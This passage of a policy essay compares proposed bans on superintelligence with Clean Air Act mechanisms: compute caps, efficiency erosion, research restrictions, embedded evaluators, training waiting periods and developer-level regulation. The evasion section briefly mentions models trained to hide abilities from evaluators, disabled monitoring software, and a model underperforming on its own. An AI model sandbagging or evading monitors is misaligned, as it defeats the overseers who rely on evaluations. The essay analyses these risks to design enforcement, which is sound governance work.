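### How superintelligence fares under the legal tests

Superintelligence partly meets the legal test in sections 111(h) and 112(h). Like a demolition site, a model has no smokestack to monitor. But the ceramics case suggests that a lack of measurements isn't enough to meet the test, and evaluators can test for some specific abilities, such as hacking. By the logic of those sections, legislators should set limits on results where tests work and prescribe methods elsewhere. Choosing those methods is difficult because AI developers know of no way to make a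 superintelligence safe that is as dependable as wetting asbestos to reduce dust.

Under section 112(r) of the Clean Air Act, the EPA lists substances that "are known to cause or may reasonably be anticipated to cause" death or serious harm in an accidental release. The second half of that test can be met before any harm has occurred. If legislators applied the same standard to AI, warnings from leading scientists might satisfy it, though a skeptic could say "reasonably" demands more than arguments about feedback loops. It would then make sense to give developers a duty of care and require a worst-case analysis. But the owner of an ammonia tank can calculate the area a worst-case release would affect, because the tank holds a known amount. The worst case for a superintelligence might affect everyone on Earth, and planning an emergency response to that would be nearly meaningless.

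The case for a production ban is strongest when people can't contain a release or reverse the harm. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear, it would be harder to contain or reverse than lead or CFC pollution. Courts and governments have sometimes accepted restrictions before the evidence of harm was complete, as in the *Ethyl* decision and the Montreal Protocol.

Even these environmental laws rested on much more evidence than anyone has about superintelligence. Doctors had treated lead poisoning for centuries, and chemists had shown in the laboratory how chlorine destroys ozone. When Congress wrote section 112(r), it could name 16 dangerous chemicals in the statute, including methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal. Superintelligence has no such accident record, and the AI break-ins of 2026 involved much weaker systems.

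The listed chemicals are also easy to identify. An inspector can use a simple test to confirm that a tank contains ammonia, then read the gauge and compare the amount with the 10,000-pound threshold. Inspecting a file of model weights would show its size but not whether it contains a superintelligence. A law that copied the chemical rules would need a trigger that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used to train the model.

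## Which parts of the emissions model remain usable?

Much of the emissions model becomes usable again if legislators limit the computing power used to build a model rather than the model's intelligence. Inspectors can measure computing power almost as reliably as a stack monitor measures sulfur dioxide. But computing power is only a proxy for the danger, and it becomes a less accurate one every year.

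### A cap that inspectors can meter

The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft agreement that Scher and three colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors wouldn't have to apply that definition. Scher would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training, so the draft limits training compute instead. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

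| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Over 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the draft, nobody may house or connect more computing capacity than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored site. Someone with a small private cluster could train small models freely but would need two years to reach the ban's threshold.

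A developer planning a run in the middle range must submit its training code, data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. If the model starts to show worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body can pause the training. A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Many of those models are already public, so governments can't stop people from using them but might keep people from greatly improving them.

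The metering is simple in principle:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Operations, like tons of gas, can be added up across machines and days, and the number of chips limits how many a site can perform in a given time. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. A data center with 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of top speed would reach 10^24 operations in about 70 hours. Inspectors can also install a meter at the site and check the owner's figures against its power use, heat and network traffic.

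It is harder to tell training from the ordinary use of a finished model. Training with 2025 methods required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore let a site run old models but require cables too slow for training new ones.

Nuclear inspectors also monitor a weapon's ingredients before anyone builds the weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb, and it plans its inspections to detect if that much goes missing. A country may own tons of plutonium under inspection, so these amounts aren't caps, but governments have sometimes agreed to caps too. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. Scher points to the IAEA's 1,400 surveillance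 cameras and 23,000 seals as a precedent for monitoring data centers around the clock.

The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics. Some experts think a skilled designer needs well under 8 kilograms, but unlike the computing power needed to train a given AI model, that figure doesn't shrink every year.

### How long a fixed cap would last

Scher uses an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, as developers find better training methods. If a government leaves its cap alone, the cap therefore permits more capable models each year:

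effective cap after t years = original cap × (yearly gain)^t

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective cap after 2 years | After 5 years | Time until a run of 10^22 matches a run of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.4 times the original | 2.5 times | 25 years |
| 2 times | 4 times | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 9 times | 81 times | 59,049 times | 2.1 years |

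If training efficiency triples each year, a developer who stays at the cap can build a model after two years that would have taken nine times as much computing at the start. After a little more than four years, a training run that needs no approval and takes a week on $500,000 worth of chips produces a model as capable as one trained at the ban's threshold today.

The threefold figure comes from a March 2024 paper and may now be too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers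 thought much of the speedup came from AI itself. Neither figure measures training efficiency alone, since companies have also bought more chips. But if AI doubled the speed of efficiency research, each year would bring two years' gains, as in the last row of the table.

A cap might also slow the gains. Researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which a cap would forbid, and some improvements may help only large models. The old trend is unlikely to continue unchanged under a ban, although nobody has tested this.

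Erosion also makes secret projects easier. Scher thinks governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. Finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. A developer running H100s at 40 percent of their top speed would need about 29,000 of them to finish in 100 days, and intelligence agencies would probably notice. If the number of operations needed fell by a factor of three each year, the same project would take about 3,300 chips after two years and about 360 after four.

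### Why the cap needs a second ban

Scher's answer is to restrict research as well as training. The draft's restrictions cover work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. The table shows that if they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2 times, the time before unapproved runs matched those banned today would grow from four years to 25.

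But restrictions on research again require officials to monitor an activity that is hard to measure. An improvement to a training method may begin as a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head. The draft would restrict methods that "would significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", so officials would still have to judge capability, and they would have to do it before anyone had built the model.

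The draft's enforcement tools are interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside organizations that might be doing restricted work. Scher estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher concedes that a project on a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

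One research success that evades the ban could also undo years of enforcement, because everyone could then use the idea, whereas a breach of a sulfur dioxide ban releases some extra gas. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by an estimated factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress if efficiency triples each year.

Restricting research also raises legal problems. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when the creator is a private citizen. Scher calls research restrictions "normally a bad idea" and defends them only as necessary in this case.

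### What a cap on training compute misses

In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators were relying too heavily on the size of pretraining runs. Large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments could watch a few rich companies and roughly predict what their next models would do. If developers found other ways to make models more capable, such as letting them reason for longer before answering, thresholds based on run size would miss much of the progress. More companies might also reach the frontier, which would make it harder for officials to know whom to watch.

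Caputo gives the example of the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The threshold applies to the cumulative compute "used for its training", and Caputo doubts that this phrase covers reasoning models well, because some of their ability comes from computation they do while answering.

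Part of Caputo's argument is out of date. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their large pretraining runs at the time, and Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching a limit. OpenAI's loss curve has fallen faster since then, so either there was no limit or it was temporary. Caputo's main point still holds, because two models can have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities, as GPT-4o and o1 showed.

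Scher's draft closes some of this gap by counting reinforcement learning and other later training toward the limit. It doesn't count methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompts. It also lets people keep running existing models, which Scher defended by saying that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running.

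That defense is weaker at the end of 2026. Anthropic says AI now speeds up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Scher anticipated this and wrote that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments have to control the use of models as well as their training. Inspectors would then need to know what people were asking a model, which is far more intrusive than counting operations.

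### The cost of forbidding harmless systems

A cap on training compute also forbids models that aren't dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. They include DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and neither of which has caused a catastrophe. Scher's cap would forbid a company from training a new model with that many operations, even for translation or customer service.

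The draft offers exceptions for activities that officials consider safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology. These would preserve some useful work, but someone has to decide whether each system is safe. That is probably manageable for software that reads X-rays, but much harder for a general model whose developer promises to use it only for medicine.

Scher accepts the loss of useful AI in order to avoid extinction. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk, but less useful AI is lost if crossing the threshold triggers an investigation instead of a ban. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP works this way, since a company above it takes on extra duties but may still sell its model. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some extra paperwork. Under a ban, however, someone would still have to decide which models above the threshold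 to forbid.

### Metering, checking and reporting

When a plant's monitor is out of service too often, the owner must report the most the plant could have emitted. A compute cap could use the same rule. Suppose the meters fail for 48 hours at the data center with 10,000 H100s. At its usual speed, the site performs about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time. If the law assumed that every chip had been training at top speed, the recorded total would be 1.7 × 10^24, which is over the ban's limit.

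Scher's draft is stricter still, requiring the owner to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't verify. Neither rule helps with an undeclared data center. A regulator also couldn't fill in a worst-case value for a model's capability, because that capability has no known maximum.

Air law also requires outside testers to check a plant's monitor against separate equipment. The nearest equivalent in AI is METR's work at Anthropic, where it analyzed internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October 2026. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the plants they audited, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

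The weakness is that the company controls what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, a fair one, was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't check which one is right.

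OpenAI has made similar arrangements. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company within agreed limits. They may publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Smokestack testers use a reference method written by the EPA, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for regulation, which describes how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it describes the measurement methods, the thresholds or the assessing institutions. Giving evaluators more access won't fix this until there is agreement on what they should measure.

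For regular reporting, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses. Anthropic has published a first set of figures and plans to have independent evaluators monitor them.

These numbers would be useful, especially if every company reported them in the same way. Computing power is the closest to tons of gas, since a company can count it and an auditor can compare the count with the electricity bill. The share of research that AI performs is much vaguer. If an AI system writes all the code for an experiment that a person thought of, the company could report AI's share as 10 percent or 90 percent, depending on how it counts. If the law ever set a limit on that share, companies would be tempted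 to change their figures by changing the definition.

Scher's draft relies on simpler reports. Each country would submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days, about as often as American power plants report their emissions. It would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips.

### Permission before training

An American company can't start building a large new power plant or refinery until it has an air permit. To get one, it has to show, usually with a computer model, that the plant won't push pollution in the surrounding area above the legal limits. This is the part of air law that best suits a danger nobody could correct afterwards, because the regulator can refuse before construction begins.

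Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants something similar for AI, although he opposes a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes five principles for a law that would slow it down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, summarizes them as follows:

- Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
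- The government or licensed outside testers would test the models and could block training as well as release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain levels of capability, a company couldn't train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

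The power to block training is the closest to an air permit. But AI developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from a training plan the way an engineer can predict a power plant's emissions from its design. The tester would have to rely on the planned computing power, the developer's safeguards and the behavior of the previous model. The last principle also depends on measuring capability, so it has the same problems as benchmarks and loss.

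The waiting period avoids most of those problems because anyone can count days. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, which Amodei calls an experiment that may be extended. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

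A waiting period lengthens each development cycle by a larger proportion as AI research gets faster. If a new generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 75 percent longer. If AI shortens development to 10 days, the same wait makes the cycle ten times as long. No matter how fast development becomes, a company that needs each model to build the next can complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, compared with 26 with a 14-day wait.

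In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks this is nowhere near enough. He compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and even six waits of 90 days would total only about a year and a half.

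That criticism is right if the goal is to prevent superintelligence. A speed limit lets a company eventually reach any level of capability, and it doesn't limit how much each generation may improve on the last. The rule also has a practical gap, since Anthropic's staff are allowed to use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. A better method for monitoring a model can also be a better method for training one, so someone inside the company has to decide which research counts as safety work.

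Still, a waiting period is easy to combine with a ban. Testers could use the time to look for forbidden abilities before the model had helped build its successor. If they found one, deleting the model then would remove much more of the danger than deleting it three months later.

### Keeping the limit in the right place

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national air quality standards with an "adequate margin of safety". The agency can therefore choose a limit below the lowest level at which researchers have demonstrated harm, to allow for harms they haven't found yet.

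Scher sets the 10^24 cap with the same purpose. Given the methods of 2025, the draft places it below the level at which its authors expect danger, partly as a buffer against better training methods. But a margin for clean air stays roughly where the EPA puts it, while a margin in computing power wears away:

years until the margin is gone = ln(margin) / ln(yearly gain)

If a dangerous run would take ten times as many operations as the cap allows, a threefold yearly gain uses up that margin in about two years. A hundredfold margin lasts about four years. Nobody knows how large the initial margin is, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous run would take.

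Governments can respond by revising the cap. The EPA has to review its air quality standards every five years, which is often enough because the effects of pollution on people's lungs change little in that time. If efficiency triples each year, a compute cap would be 243 times looser after five years. Anthropic's policy framework proposes that an agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers. A cap reviewed yearly would still become three times looser between reviews.

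Scher's draft allows a faster response. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change would last 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it, so either country could restore a looser cap by doing nothing. That default seems poorly suited to a rule that needs constant tightening.

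Legislators could avoid repeated votes by writing a falling cap into the law, as the Montreal Protocol did with its schedule for CFCs. If they assumed a threefold gain a year, the limit on unmonitored chips would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years, and to one after about two and a half. Officials would soon be registering individual computers. Scher doubts they could do this and thinks it would be wrong to try, which is another reason the draft restricts research instead of relying on a falling cap.

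### Catching evasion

American law forbids carmakers from installing a device that defeats a car's emission controls. This let prosecutors punish Volkswagen for rigging the test, as well as for any pollution its cars caused. A ban on superintelligence could likewise make it a crime to train a model to hide its abilities from evaluators, or to disable the software that monitors it. The government would then have to prove only that the company had cheated, which is easier than proving that a model was superintelligent.

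Scher's draft contains a version of this for computing power. It bars countries from splitting up or hiding chip clusters to keep them under the limit, and it restricts research on training methods designed to evade the thresholds. Employees who report violations would get protection from retaliation and, if they needed it, asylum. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts wouldn't bind them. These rules could catch a dishonest company, but they would do little about a model that underperformed without anyone having trained it to.

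The Acid Rain Program's penalty is automatic, so the EPA doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Charging an AI company for each excess operation would make less sense, because a rich company might pay for the right to build something catastrophic. Automatic fines suit the supporting rules better, because an official can establish without running a benchmark that an incident report is late, a chip cluster is undeclared or a meter reading is missing. A large fine for each day a company failed to report a break-in would have added up over the three months that Australia waited to hear about its Medicare portal.

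Exceeding a compute cap should automatically stop the run. Scher wants chips that officials can disable remotely if they can't verify how the owner is using them. Current chips aren't secure enough for this. Scher cites an estimate that good versions would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones might be ready within months. A switch that can turn off the world's AI chips would be a target for hackers, and someone would have to make sure that using it didn't shut down systems hospitals rely on.

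Paying an automatic penalty shouldn't entitle a company to do harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable under ordinary tort law even when they have complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Where ordinary performance standards suit AI

Some AI systems cause harm often enough for a regulator to count it. Suppose a city allows driverless taxis two injury crashes per million miles, and one company's fleet drives 100 million miles a year. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about 200 such crashes a year, and chance would usually change that number by no more than 28 either way. If the company reports 300, it is clearly over the limit.

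All three conditions for an emissions limit hold in this case. The regulator can count crashes from police reports and insurance claims, which the company doesn't control. A fleet with 5 percent more crashes does about 5 percent more damage. If the company exceeds the limit, it can change the software in every car and find out within months whether the change worked. The regulator doesn't need to understand the software or know how intelligent it is.

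The same approach could work for the error rate of a system that reads medical scans, or for how often a customer service agent charges the wrong amount. It works less well when victims don't know the system harmed them. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program may never find out why, so the regulator would have to test the program with sample applications instead of waiting for complaints. Companies could also make their figures look better than they should, for example by keeping their taxis on easy roads, so regulators would need separate limits for different conditions.

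Such a standard doesn't work for rare disasters. If a system completes a million tasks without a serious failure, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 330,000. That is reassuring for a billing system, but not for a system that could do permanent harm by failing once, especially if the next version behaves differently.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating each frontier AI developer as a whole company, instead of setting separate rules for each model or use. The law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. Officials could then look at how the company protects its model weights, how it uses unreleased models and whether its managers listen to its safety staff.

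Regulating companies by their research spending would address several of the problems with limits on models. A company can split one model into several, or make a model much more capable after training, but it can't easily hide a billion-dollar research budget. The law would also cover models that the company never releases, which are the hardest for outsiders to test. It would not apply to small firms and universities, even if one of their experiments used a lot of computing power.

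Anthropic proposed a mixture of the two approaches in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks.

Spending is also a proxy, and it becomes less reliable in much the same way as computing power. If the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, well below the threshold. A thief who stole a finished model would need to spend almost nothing, and a secret government project might never publish a budget.

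Regulating the developer is mostly a management-based approach, because it establishes whom officials supervise and lets them check whether the company is careful. A legislature that wants to ban superintelligence would still have to define the forbidden system, though inspectors already working inside the company would have a better chance of noticing such a system before it was finished.
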